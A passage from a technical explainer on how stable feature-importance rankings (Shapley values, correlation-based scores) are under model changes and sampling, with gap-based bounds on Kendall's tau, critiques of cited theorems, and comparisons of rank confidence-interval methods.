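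Later theorems extend the sensitivity result to groups of features, using the square root of the score. For a single standardised feature, the constant is $L\sqrt{1+r^2}/r$ and the square root of the score is $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the size of the correlation, so their product is again $L$. When the features are not standardised, the printed bound can be too small. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 2, the bound is $L|t|/2$, which the linear model $g(x) = Lx$ exceeds.

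### What holds for the squared correlation

Several of the paper's claims are correct if we define the score as $r^2$. This score lies between 0 and 1, does not depend on the units or zero point of a feature or the output, and ranks features in the same order as the absolute correlation. The score $r^2/(1+r^2)$ gives the same ranking. The version that centres the feature at $m$ lacks these properties because it gives a lower score to a feature whose mean is far from the output's mean.

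The squared correlation also has a tidy bound for output changes. Let $a$ be the angle between $\tilde x$ and the old outputs $\tilde y$, and let $b$ be the angle between $\tilde x$ and the new outputs. The two scores are $\cos^2 a$ and $\cos^2 b$, and

$$\cos^2 a-\cos^2 b = \sin(b-a)\,\sin(b+a).$$

The second sine is at most 1 in size. The angles $a$ and $b$ differ by at most the angle between the old and new outputs, and as long as the errors are smaller than the outputs' own spread, the sine of that angle is at most $\|\tilde e\|/\|\tilde y\|$. Therefore

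$$|r'^2-r^2| \le \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(e)}{\mathrm{SD}(y)}.$$

If the RMS error exceeds the standard deviation, the right side is greater than 1 and the inequality holds automatically. For an RMS error of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit on the change in $r^2$ is 0.05, half the limit of 0.1 for the correlation. The score $r^2/(1+r^2)$ changes by no more than $r^2$ does, so the same limit applies to it.

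The one-row theorem also holds for $r^2$ if the output variance has a positive lower limit and the outputs, the change $\delta$ and the feature's standardized values have upper limits. The feature's value in the changed row matters here, unlike under the printed definition, because covariance depends on how feature values are paired with outputs. Without an upper limit on the feature's values, the guarantee weakens to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The paper's theorem on Kendall's tau also depends on the gaps between scores.

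### Questions to put to a moment-based bound

The first check is what the constant depends on. Substituting the constant from the proof into the inequality takes a minute and shows whether it cancels the score. A rate such as $1/n$ also needs a constant that stays fixed as $n$ grows, a requirement the one-row theorem did not meet.

Any score that is a ratio needs a denominator bounded away from zero, and assuming finite second moments doesn't guarantee this. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper on a different score, gives more explicit conditions. Its ranking bounds require limits on the error in each component of the score, a denominator bounded away from zero, and a sufficient margin between the scores.

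It also helps to identify which quantity each result assumes changes by a limited amount, and which quantity's change it then bounds. The correlation bound assumes a limited change in the model's outputs on the sample and bounds the change in a feature's score. The sensitivity theorem assumes a limited change in one applicant's income and bounds the change in that applicant's predicted risk. Neither income nor predicted risk is an importance score.

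## From a change in scores to a bound on Kendall's tau

If the model's outputs change by at most 0.015, each Shapley value in the running example changes by at most 0.03. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how far apart the features' scores are.

### The gap rule

Suppose feature $i$ scores higher than feature $j$ by a gap $g$, and no score moves by more than $\Delta$. In the worst case $i$ falls by $\Delta$ and $j$ rises by $\Delta$, which leaves a gap of $g - 2\Delta$. Two features can therefore swap order only if their gap is below $2\Delta$.

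Let $N$ be the number of pairs with gaps below $2\Delta$. At most $N$ pairs can become discordant, so without ties

$$\tau \ge 1 - \frac{2N}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

If ties are possible, the bound still holds for the plain version of tau, provided $N$ also counts pairs whose gap is exactly $2\Delta$.

In the running example, $\Delta$ is 0.012, so only pairs with gaps below 0.024 could swap. B and C, with a gap of 0.02, are the only such pair, and the bound is 0.8. But the analyst needs both sets of scores to compute $\Delta$, and in advance knows only that it is at most $2\varepsilon = 0.03$. This raises the threshold to $4\varepsilon = 0.06$, which also puts C and D, with a gap of 0.05, at risk and lowers the bound to 0.6.

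The rule works for any importance score with a bound on $\Delta$. For example, if the squared correlation between a feature and the output can change by at most 0.05, two features whose squared correlations differ by more than 0.1 keep their order.

### A tighter threshold for Shapley values

The $4\varepsilon$ threshold allows for one score falling by $2\varepsilon$ while another rises by $2\varepsilon$. Two Shapley values can't change this way, because they are computed from many of the same outputs.

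Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the outputs $f(x_S)$. A set that contains both $i$ and $j$ has the same weight in both scores, and so does a set that contains neither. When we subtract one score from the other, these terms cancel and leave

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_{S\cup\{j\}})\bigr).$$

Each bracket compares two outputs that differ only in having feature $i$ in place of feature $j$. The weights sum to 1, because the sets of each size have a combined weight of $1/(d-1)$ and there are $d-1$ possible sizes. With five features there are eight brackets. The empty set and the set of all three other features have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six sets have a weight of 1/12 each.

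If every output moves by at most $\varepsilon$, each bracket moves by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so does their weighted average. Two features can therefore swap in a signed Shapley ranking only if their gap is below $2\varepsilon$, half the previous threshold.

The running example shows that no smaller multiple of $\varepsilon$ would work. The true output change was 0.012, and the difference between B and C went from 0.02 to −0.004, a change of 0.024, which is exactly twice the output change.

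The $2\varepsilon$ threshold also holds for signed Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores, because their differences are averages of the same kind, although the leave-one-out average has only one bracket. It also holds for global rankings by average signed score if $\varepsilon$ covers every row of the explanation sample.

### Three guarantees for the same model

The analyst could also start from the Euclidean bound of Lin and colleagues, which limits the movement of the whole list of scores to $2\sqrt5\,\varepsilon = 0.067$. If all of that movement came from one score rising and another falling by the same amount, their difference would change by $\sqrt2$ times as much, or 0.095. The table compares the three thresholds for $\varepsilon = 0.015$.

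| Starting point | Gap below which a pair can swap | Pairs at risk | Tau is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean bound on all the scores | 0.095 | B–C, C–D, B–D, D–E | 0.2 |
| Bound of $2\varepsilon$ on each score | 0.060 | B–C, C–D | 0.6 |
| Bound of $2\varepsilon$ on each pair | 0.030 | B–C | 0.8 |

The observed tau was 0.8, so the pair bound could not have been higher. The Euclidean bound gets worse as features are added. With 100 features its threshold is about $28\varepsilon$, while the pair bound's threshold is still $2\varepsilon$.

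The first two guarantees are lower than necessary because they assume all the at-risk pairs can swap together. For both pairs in the second row to swap, C would have to rise above B and fall below D. That would put D above B, which can't happen under this threshold because B and D are 0.07 apart. At most one pair can swap, so tau is at least 0.8 there too. The same check raises the first row's guarantee to 0.4, since three swaps (a full reversal of B, C and D) are possible but four are not.

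If an analyst has checked that the prediction and the base value did not change, the per-score bound also falls to $1.6\varepsilon$ and the threshold to 0.048, just below the gap between C and D. The pair bound stays the same, because neither the prediction nor the base value appears in the difference between two Shapley values.

### Absolute scores with opposite signs

Many analysts rank features by absolute score, as Mikriukov and colleagues do before computing tau. If two scores have the same sign and neither changes sign, their order still depends on $\phi_i - \phi_j$, so the $2\varepsilon$ threshold applies.

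If $\phi_i$ is positive and $\phi_j$ negative, however, the gap between their absolute values is $|\phi_i| - |\phi_j| = \phi_i + \phi_j$. The outputs for sets with both features, or with neither, add up instead of cancelling, so the pair bound no longer applies and the analyst has to go back to the gap rule and its $4\varepsilon$.

For leave-one-out scores, the full $4\varepsilon$ is possible because both scores can rise by $2\varepsilon$, which makes the positive score larger in absolute value and the negative one smaller. For Shapley values, $4\varepsilon$ is a valid bound but slightly loose. Summing the absolute values of the weights in $\phi_i + \phi_j$ gives a maximum of $2.8\varepsilon$ with five features, and less than $3\varepsilon$ with any number.

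A threshold of $2\varepsilon$ would be too small here, because two features can swap ranks even when their absolute scores differ by more than that. For example, suppose two features in a five-feature model score 0.18 and −0.14, with $\varepsilon = 0.015$. Their absolute values differ by 0.04, which is more than $2\varepsilon = 0.03$. But the worst output change lowers both scores by 0.021, to 0.159 and −0.161, so the second feature then ranks higher.

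A Shapley value larger than $2\varepsilon$ in absolute value can't change sign. Every score in the running example is above 0.03, so the 0.8 guarantee also covers the absolute ranking. In a global ranking by average absolute score, two features' signs may agree for one applicant and differ for the next, so the analyst should use the larger threshold unless the signs agree, and can't change, in every row.

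### Pairs, intervals and tiers

The same choice between bounding scores and bounding pairs comes up with decision trees. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a tree's structure fixed and let its leaf outputs vary as if a few training examples with unknown labels had been added. If 20 of the 60 examples in a leaf belong to the target class, the leaf's output is 0.333. One more example of unknown class would put it between 20/61 and 21/61, or 0.328 and 0.344. Shapley values are weighted sums of the leaf outputs, so each Shapley value also gets an interval.

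Zhu and colleagues warn that comparing two features' intervals can be misleading, because the lowest value of one score and the highest value of the other can't occur together if they require different leaf outputs. They recommend computing the range of the difference $\phi_i - \phi_j$ with the same leaf outputs in both scores. This corresponds to the $2\varepsilon$ threshold, while comparing separate intervals corresponds to the $4\varepsilon$ threshold.

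Zhu and colleagues use the simpler interval comparison in their experiments and leave the pairwise version to future work. In one experiment, a tree predicts that a patient doesn't have diabetes, with scores of −0.137 for glucose and −0.130 for body mass index. With two added examples, the absolute score ranges from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These intervals overlap, so Zhu and colleagues call the order of the two features ambiguous, although a pairwise calculation might still have determined it.

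For a second patient, family history has a score of +0.108 and body mass index has a score of −0.093. Because the signs are opposite, ranking the two by absolute value depends on the sum of the signed scores rather than their difference. This sum is also a weighted sum of the leaf outputs and is just as easy to bound.

An analyst can confirm a whole ranking by checking only neighbouring features. If A stays above B, B above C, and so on down the list, no other pair can swap. This takes $d-1$ checks instead of $d(d-1)/2$, or 4 instead of 10 in the running example. If some checks fail, the analyst can still report tiers. With the $2\varepsilon$ threshold, the tiers in the running example are A, then B and C in either order, then D, then E.

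The lender can tell from these tiers that the three highest-ranked features are certain to remain A, B and C, because the gap between third and fourth place is 0.05, which is larger than the threshold. The top two are not certain to stay the same. In general, a top-$k$ set cannot change if the gap between places $k$ and $k+1$ is larger than the threshold, however close the features within the set are.

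### Why output change alone cannot bound tau

Every guarantee so far uses the gaps as well as $\varepsilon$. The gaps are necessary because, for any positive $\varepsilon$, two models can have outputs that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and rankings that are exact opposites.

Suppose the five scores had been 0.1630, 0.1605, 0.1580, 0.1555 and 0.1530, which sum to 0.79, as in the running example. Let the output for any feature set be the base value plus the scores of the features in it, and let the changed model have the same scores in reverse order. The two lowest-ranked features gain 0.010 and 0.005, the middle one stays the same, and the top two lose 0.005 and 0.010. The largest difference between the two models' outputs is 0.015, which occurs for the set containing only the two features that gain.

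This pair of models has the same $\varepsilon$, prediction and number of features as the running example, but tau is −1. If we divide the gaps by 1,000 and adjust the scores to keep their sum, the same reversal occurs with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.000015. A statement such as "the compressed model's outputs are within 0.001 of the original's" therefore guarantees nothing about tau unless it comes with the gaps.

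### A claimed linear bound on tau

In their paper on the Correlation Impact Ratio, Sengupta and colleagues state that the expected value of $1-\tau$ grows at most in proportion to the size of a small change. The theorem concerns models with several outputs, such as one logit per class, and changes that replace each output with a weighted sum of the outputs. The new outputs are $YM$, where $Y$ is the table of original outputs and $M$ is an invertible matrix of weights. Dividing every logit by 1.05 is a simple example.

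They measure the size of the change by

$$\kappa = \|\Sigma - M^\top \Sigma M\|_2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, and claim that the expected $1-\tau$ is at most $C\kappa$ plus terms that shrink faster than $\kappa$. The expectation is over random tie-breaking or seeds.

The paper uses $\varepsilon$ for $\kappa$, but $\kappa$ does not measure how much the outputs change. Reversing the sign of every logit can change the outputs enormously but leaves the covariances the same, so $\kappa$ is 0. A retrained model's outputs are also seldom a remix of its old ones, so the analyst could not use the theorem to answer their question even if it were correct.

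The theorem assumes a spectral gap. For each feature, the method looks for the mix of outputs that correlates most strongly with it, and the spectral gap is the difference between the best mix and the next best in the underlying eigenvalue problem. Without this gap, a tiny change could make a very different mix the best one. But the spectral gap doesn't guarantee that two features' scores are far enough apart to keep the features from swapping ranks.

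Sengupta and colleagues state the condition on score gaps only in the proof. They first argue that each score moves by at most a multiple of $\kappa$. They then assume that the gaps have "a positive fraction bounded away from 0" and conclude that the share of swapped pairs is of order $\kappa$.

To see what this step needs, let $F(t)$ be the share of pairs with a gap below $t$. If no score moves by more than $\Delta$, the gap rule gives

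$$1-\tau \le 2F(2\Delta).$$

The right side shrinks in proportion to $\Delta$ only if $F(t)$ is at most $Kt$ for some constant $K$ when $t$ is small. The bound is then $4K\Delta$. Scores drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 meet this condition on average, with $K = 2$, so if each score moves by at most 0.01, the expected $1-\tau$ is at most 0.08.

The condition in the proof is much weaker, because it keeps only some of the gaps large and allows the others to be arbitrarily small. Suppose four features score 0.300, 0.299, 0.100 and 0.099. Four of the six pairs have gaps of about 0.2, so a positive fraction of the gaps is bounded away from 0. If each score can move by 0.001, both close pairs can swap, which makes $1-\tau$ equal to 0.67. Shrinking the two small gaps and the movement by a factor of 1,000 leaves $1-\tau$ at 0.67, so no single constant $C$ works for every list of scores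 that meets the condition.

A linear bound does exist for any one fixed list without ties. If the smallest gap is $g$, no features swap until $\Delta$ exceeds $g/2$. Since $1-\tau$ is never more than 2, it is at most $4\Delta/g$. But the constant then depends on the closest pair of features, whereas in the theorem it depends on spectral gaps. In the running example, $4\Delta/g$ is 2.4 for the observed $\Delta$ of 0.012, which is above the maximum of 2, so the bound gives no information.

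Near-ties are also common, because models often have many unimportant features. If 50 of 100 features have scores very close to 0, about a quarter of all pairs are near-ties. Tau could drop to about 0.5 after a tiny change, even if the 50 important features kept their order.

The theorem has a separate problem with which outputs the score can use. If the score can use the best weighted mix of all the outputs, adjusting the weights can undo any invertible remixing. The scores then stay exactly the same for every $M$, as another lemma in the same paper states, so a bound in terms of $\kappa$ is unnecessary.

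The claim is false if the score uses only one class's logit, which the supplement's version for individual classes allows. For example, a model could have two uncorrelated logits of variance 1, with income correlated only with the first and age only with the second. Exchanging the two logits leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so $\kappa$ is 0 and the supplement's result implies identical rankings. But for the first logit, income ranks above age before the exchange and below it afterwards, so tau is −1.

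### Stating the margin openly

The *MCIR* paper by Sengupta and colleagues is more careful about score gaps. Its score is the information a feature adds about the model's output beyond what a few closely related features provide, divided by the information that the feature and those related features carry together.

The gap rule shows why the paper's ranking bounds need small component errors, a denominator away from zero and a sufficient margin between scores. Write a score as $a/b$, where $a$ is never larger than $b$. Suppose the errors in $a$ and $b$ are at most $e$, and $b$ is at least $b_0$, which is larger than $e$. Then the ratio moves by at most

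$$\Delta \le \frac{2e}{b_0-e},$$

and two features keep their order if their scores differ by more than twice this amount. With $e = 0.01$ and $b_0 = 0.51$, the score change is at most 0.04 and the required margin is 0.08. If the denominator could be as small as 0.02, the bound on the score change would be 2, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

These bounds concern errors in estimating the scores of one fixed model. To apply them to two models, an analyst would first have to show that the output change moves both pieces of information only slightly. Sengupta and colleagues also state that their faster version, which uses fewer rows, is not automatically guaranteed to preserve the ranking, so they check the agreement by experiment.

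The margin condition is hardest to meet for the kind of data the score was designed for. A feature that adds nothing beyond its neighbours scores 0, so near-duplicates will tend to have scores near 0. The bounds may separate that group from the other features, but they can't determine the order within it.

### What the worst case leaves out

A pair with a gap below $2\varepsilon$ may swap often or almost never, and the worst-case bound doesn't distinguish between the two.

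If the 32 output changes were independent and spread evenly between −0.015 and 0.015, the difference between two Shapley values would change with a standard deviation of 0.005. The gap between B and C is four times as large, so they would almost never swap. They did swap in the running example because the output changes were coordinated across the feature sets.

The analyst can calculate the average tau from the probability that each pair swaps. Without ties, the expected value of $1-\tau$ is exactly twice the average of these probabilities. Suppose that over many retrained models, each difference between two scores varies normally around its original value with a standard deviation of 0.02. B and C then swap in about 16 percent of the models, C and D in 0.6 percent, and other pairs hardly ever. Although the average tau is high, at 0.97, one applicant in six would get a different second reason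 if the lender drew a new model for each applicant.

Zhu and colleagues also compute less pessimistic intervals by averaging the endpoints over random placements of the added examples among the leaves, instead of assuming the most harmful placement. For the first diabetes patient, the absolute scores then range from 0.135 to 0.138 for glucose and from 0.128 to 0.131 for body mass index, so the intervals no longer overlap. Some placements could still reverse the order, because the endpoints are averages. The averaged intervals also still assume the most harmful labels, so they don't give the probability of a swap.

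Conti and colleagues treat each feature's score as a distribution and measure, on a bounded scale, how well each pair of distributions is separated. This describes typical variation better than a worst-case interval, but it doesn't account for how the two scores vary together. If every retraining raises or lowers the scores of B and C together, their distributions may overlap heavily even though B and C never change order. Recording the difference between the two scores for each retrained model avoids this problem.

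Strongly correlated features can swap ranks even when the gap between their scores is large. *The Attribution Impossibility* derives how unevenly gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small trees, can divide credit between two such features. In the simplest case, the feature the model happens to use first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the score of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This ratio is about 25 at a correlation of 0.98, although the paper describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. Retraining can change which feature is used first, and therefore which one gets most of the credit.

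This is consistent with the gap rule because, for Shapley values, such a swap requires the output to change by more than half the gap on at least one feature set. With baseline or marginal removal, that change may occur only on artificial rows, so an analyst who estimated $\varepsilon$ from real applicants alone could wrongly conclude that the pair could not swap.

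## How many samples a stable ranking needs

Whether two features can swap ranks depends on the gap between their scores, which in practice the analyst can only estimate. A different set of 50 applicants would give slightly different average scores, and so would another run of an explainer that samples feature sets. More samples reduce this noise if they match its source, which is applicants in the first case and feature sets in the second.

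### Four sample sizes

A global SHAP ranking depends on four samples. The training rows determine the model. The analyst averages local scores over the explanation rows. The background rows supply replacement values for removed features. The fourth is a random sample of feature sets, which the explainer draws when there are too many to evaluate them all.

Enlarging one sample does not remove the noise from another. Suppose two analysts each average over a million explanation rows but use different sets of 100 background rows. Each analyst reuses the same 100 background rows for every explanation row, so the error from those background rows doesn't average out. Extra explanation rows also don't remove a real difference between models trained on different data.

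The noise from sampling feature sets does average out if the explainer draws new sets for each explanation row. With $n$ explanation rows and $m$ sampled sets per row, the variance of an average signed score is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the exact scores across rows and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of a feature's contribution across feature sets. If both are 0.2 and $m$ is 100, the second term is only 1 percent of the first, so extra rows help far more than extra feature sets. Neuhof and Benjamini found a similar pattern for permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when the analyst shuffles one feature's values. The scores varied less with more rows, but extra shuffles per row made almost no difference.

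Absolute scores are an exception, because noise makes small ones too large. Suppose a feature's true score is 0 for every applicant, but each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average absolute estimate is then about 0.008, and the analyst can reduce it only by sampling more feature sets per applicant, not by including more applicants.

### One changed row and a new sample

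Suppose the analyst computes global scores from $n$ applicants. The gap between B and C is then the average, over those applicants, of B's score minus C's score.

If the model's outputs are probabilities, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so replacing one applicant moves the average by at most $2/n$. Changing one output also has an effect of order $1/n$. With 10,000 applicants, the limit for replacing one is 0.0002.

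Drawing a new sample replaces every row, but the changes go in both directions and mostly cancel. If the differences are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, their sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt n$, so their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and 10,000 rows, this is 0.002, ten times the most that replacing one row can change the average.

The one-row theorem of Sengupta and colleagues doesn't describe sampling error, even under conditions where it holds. Its rate is $1/n$, while sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using 100 times as many rows cuts sampling error by a factor of 10 rather than 100.

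### Rows needed to separate two features

Suppose the true average scores of B and C differ by $g = 0.02$, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.2$ across applicants. The number of rows needed to tell B and C apart depends on what the analyst assumes.

In large samples, the average difference is approximately normal, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ each way. Setting this equal to the gap gives

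$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{g}\right)^2 = 19.6^2 \approx 384.2,$$

or 385 rows.

Chebyshev's inequality assumes only a finite variance. It limits the probability that the average misses its true value by $g$ or more to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n g^2} = \frac{100}{n},$$

which falls to 5 percent at 2,000 rows.

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the differences instead of their variance. For values between −1 and 1, the bound is $2e^{-ng^2/2}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $n = 2\ln 40/g^2$, or 18,445 rows. This figure is so large mainly because the bound must hold for standard deviations as high as 1, the maximum for values in this range. That is five times the actual standard deviation and would require 25 times as many rows even under the normal approximation.

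An analyst who knows both the variance and the range can use Bernstein's inequality, which gives 864 rows. Like Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's, it is valid at any sample size, but it requires only about twice as many rows as the normal approximation.

| Assumption about the differences | Gap 0.02 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.02, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average is approximately normal | 385 | 1,537 | 788 |
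| Range and variance known (Bernstein) | 864 | 3,200 | 1,403 |
| Variance known (Chebyshev) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Range known (Hoeffding) | 18,445 | 73,778 | 29,958 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of rows needed, or nearly quadruples it under Bernstein's bound. The last column covers all ten pairs of five features, assuming every gap is at least 0.02. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any error below 5 percent by limiting each pair's chance of error to 0.5 percent. With 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, the number of rows rises to only about 1,950 under the normal approximation but to 9.9 million under Chebyshev's bound.

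With 385 rows, B and C come out in the wrong order in about 2.5 percent of samples. Establishing their order with a confidence interval takes more rows, because the observed gap falls below 0.02 in about half of all samples and the interval then includes 0. The analyst needs 785 rows for the interval to exclude 0 in 80 percent of samples.

These formulas use the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, which depends on how the scores vary together. If B's and C's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is also 0.2. The analyst needs 769 rows if the scores are uncorrelated, but only 77 if their correlation is 0.9. Comparing a separate confidence interval for each feature ignores this correlation, so it loses the reduction in rows.

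The analyst usually has to estimate the gap from a small first sample, and that estimate can be badly off. In the bike-rental data of Neuhof and Benjamini, the scores of working day and month differed by 4.96 in one sample of 50 rows and by 2.56 in a sample of 1,000. Using the first figure in the formula instead of the second would make the planned sample just over a quarter of the size needed.

Sampling error adds to the effect of an output change. With $\varepsilon = 0.015$, retraining can shrink the gap between two average signed Shapley values by up to 0.03. If the true gap between C and D is 0.05, at least 0.02 remains, and 385 new rows are enough to keep the risk of a wrong order near 2.5 percent. If the true gap between B and C is 0.02, no number of rows can guarantee their order, because retraining alone could reverse it.

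### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini compare features in pairs and use the results to give each feature a range of possible ranks. They start from a table with one row per explained case and one column per feature, usually containing absolute SHAP values.

1. For each pair of features, subtract one column from the other and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above or below zero. Seven features require 42 one-sided tests.
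2. Correct the p-values for the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. An alternative called Min-P uses resampled data to allow for correlation between the tests.
3. For each feature, count how many others score significantly higher and how many score significantly lower.
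4. The feature's best possible place is one plus the number of features significantly above it. Its worst possible place is the total number of features minus the number significantly below it.

The results below use 50 rows of the bike-rental data and a confidence level of 90 percent. Places are counted from the top of the ranking.

| Feature | Average score | Possible places |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
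| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

Working day scores significantly lower than hour and year and significantly higher than weather and day. Its score doesn't differ significantly from those of temperature and month, so it could rank third, fourth or fifth.

With a probability of at least 90 percent, all the intervals simultaneously contain their features' true places, meaning the places they would have if the analyst could explain the same model on infinitely many rows. To see why, suppose an interval puts working day no higher than third when it is truly second. Step 3 must then have counted two features above it when only one belongs there, so at least one significant result was false. The correction in step 2 keeps the probability of any false significant result at or below 10 percent.

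The intervals also give a shortlist that contains the true top three features with at least 90 percent probability. It includes every feature whose interval reaches the top three: hour, year, temperature and working day.

In most of the simulations, the intervals were wider than necessary. The target was for all the intervals in a sample to contain the true ranks 90 percent of the time, but they did so almost 100 percent of the time. In one simulation with 50 features, 1,000 rows and no ties, a feature's best and worst possible ranks were about 16 places apart on average. An analyst who reports such intervals is unlikely to make a false claim but may have little to say about the middle of the list.

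The guarantee can fail badly when a few rows have extreme scores. With a random forest and 30 features whose scores had very long tails, the Holm version covered every feature's true rank in only 8 percent of 100-row samples and 1 percent of 3,000-row samples. Min-P's coverage fell from 63 to 14 percent between the same sample sizes. A sample that misses the rare extreme rows gives a wrong average and too small a standard deviation, so the t-test treats a chance difference as significant. Because the forest's outputs are bounded, the normal approximation must eventually become accurate as the sample grows, but 3,000 rows were far too few.

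Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test for such data. Many robust tests compare medians or trimmed averages, so the resulting ranking may order features by their typical scores rather than their average scores.

The same procedure can handle variation from training. Another experiment used random forests trained on different samples of 3,000 rows from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal histories, and treated each model's global scores as one row of the table. It compared the intervals from 10 models with those from 40. These intervals describe the average scores over many retrained models, so with enough models each interval can shrink to a single rank, even if individual models still disagree about the order.

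### Testing from the top down

An analyst who needs to rank only the top few features can use Goldwasser and Hooker's method, which starts with the highest-ranked feature and works down. The method assumes that the estimated scores are independent, normal and unbiased, with known variances. Shapley Sampling, which averages a feature's contributions over randomly chosen feature sets, roughly meets these conditions because it draws separate sets for each feature.

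Suppose the scores in the running example are estimates with a standard error of 0.01. The procedure first compares A with each lower-ranked feature and keeps the largest p-value. A leads B by 0.12, about 8.5 standard errors of the difference, so A passes easily.

B is next, and leads C by 0.02, or 1.41 standard errors of the difference. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.079, but the analyst chose to test whether B is higher only after seeing that B came out ahead. If the two were really tied, B would lead in half of all samples, so the p-value has to be calculated within that half, which doubles it to 0.157. B's lead is not significant at the 5 percent level, so the procedure stops, having confirmed only A's first place.

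All the confirmed places are correct with probability at least 95 percent. The method needs no correction for the number of pairs, because it confirms a feature's place only if the feature passes the test against its closest rival, and it stops at the first failure.

A second version tests whether the top $k$ features are the right ones, regardless of their order. For $k=3$, it compares A, B and C with D and E. The hardest comparison is C against D, with a p-value of about 0.0004. So we can confirm the top three features from the same data, but not which feature ranks second.

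To settle the order of B and C, the analyst can estimate the required number of feature sets from

$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2),$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the two features' contributions. This is the earlier normal formula for independent scores. If the standard error of 0.01 came from 100 feature sets, each standard deviation is 0.1 and the answer is 193 sets per feature. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin such as 10 percent. Even then, a new test would confirm the order only about 54 percent of the time if the true gap is 0.02.

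The analyst can't simply keep adding samples until a test passes, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false result. SPRT-SHAP, one of two algorithms Goldwasser and Hooker offer for this problem, uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It divides the probability of the data if the observed gap between two features is real by their probability if the features are tied. It confirms a feature's place in the ranking only when this ratio is large enough for every rival feature. With a 10 percent false-positive rate and a 20 percent false-negative rate, the threshold is 8. The analyst can check the ratio as often as they like.

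When a comparison fails, StableSHAP discards the samples for both features and draws as many new ones as the formula gives. This makes the tests independent, but each new test still adds a chance of error. If two features are truly tied, two independent tests at the 10 percent level give a 19 percent chance of confirming an order that doesn't exist. The published argument for the method's validity doesn't account for this, so the support for its error rate comes mainly from experiments.

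In those experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker explained neural-network predictions for 30 inputs from each of five datasets, with 50 runs per input. They treated the most common ranking as correct. Tests on finished SHAP runs never exceeded the chosen error rate for any input. StableSHAP didn't either, although it reached the 20 percent limit exactly on three datasets. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but often ran out of samples. At the 10 percent level, it couldn't confirm the order of the top five features on any dataset.

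The tests on finished runs also show that an ordinary SHAP run may establish little of the ranking. On the German credit data, they confirmed a median of one place per input at the 5 percent level, and for more than a quarter of the inputs even the top feature was uncertain.

The top-down method tended to confirm more places in the ranking than Neuhof and Benjamini's method, which must correct for every pair. But it gives no intervals for the features below the point where it stops. It also assumes independent scores, and global scores averaged over the same applicants can be strongly correlated. Paired tests are therefore safer for global rankings, while the top-down method is better suited to one applicant's sampled Shapley values.

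### Smaller datasets and bootstrap samples

Many analysts check stability by recomputing a ranking on fewer rows. Sengupta and colleagues do this for their Correlation Impact Ratio when they train a model on a smaller dataset. They accept the smaller dataset if its ranking has the same top eight features as the full dataset's (a top-8 overlap of 1.00) and Kendall's tau over those features is at least 0.95.

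Eight features form 28 pairs, so one discordant pair lowers tau to 0.93, below the second condition's threshold of 0.95. Without ties, a single comparison can therefore meet the condition only if all eight features keep the same order. If the threshold applies to an average over many comparisons, it allows an average of about 0.7 discordant pairs per comparison.

Sampling error depends on how many rows the analyst keeps, not on their share of the dataset. The paper also claims that rankings stay stable with only 20 to 40 percent of the rows, but 20 percent is 1,200 rows in its synthetic vehicle dataset (6,000 rows) and about 359 in its Digits dataset (1,797 rows). To separate two features with a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 1,200 rows would be enough, but 359 would be slightly too few.

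Sengupta and colleagues derive a minimum size for the smaller dataset from a theorem about loss, the model's average prediction error. The theorem bounds the difference in loss between the two models using three terms. Two of them shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n'}$, where $n'$ is the number of rows kept. The third shrinks more slowly when the model has more than four outputs. With ten outputs, halving this third term takes about 11 times as many rows.

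The formula contains unspecified constants, so it gives a rate of improvement but not a number of rows. It also does not cover the ranking, because none of its three terms depends on the gaps between scores.

Another common check is the bootstrap, which draws $n$ rows with replacement from the $n$ available rows and repeats the calculation many times. Sengupta and colleagues use 100 such samples. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, confidence intervals made from the middle 90 or 95 percent of each feature's ranks across bootstrap samples did not always reach their stated coverage.

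Ties show why the bootstrap interval for a feature's rank can be too narrow. If ten features have equal true scores, any of them could equally well take any of the ten places, but in a given sample one of them leads by chance. The bootstrap samples are drawn from that sample, so the same feature tends to stay near the top in them.

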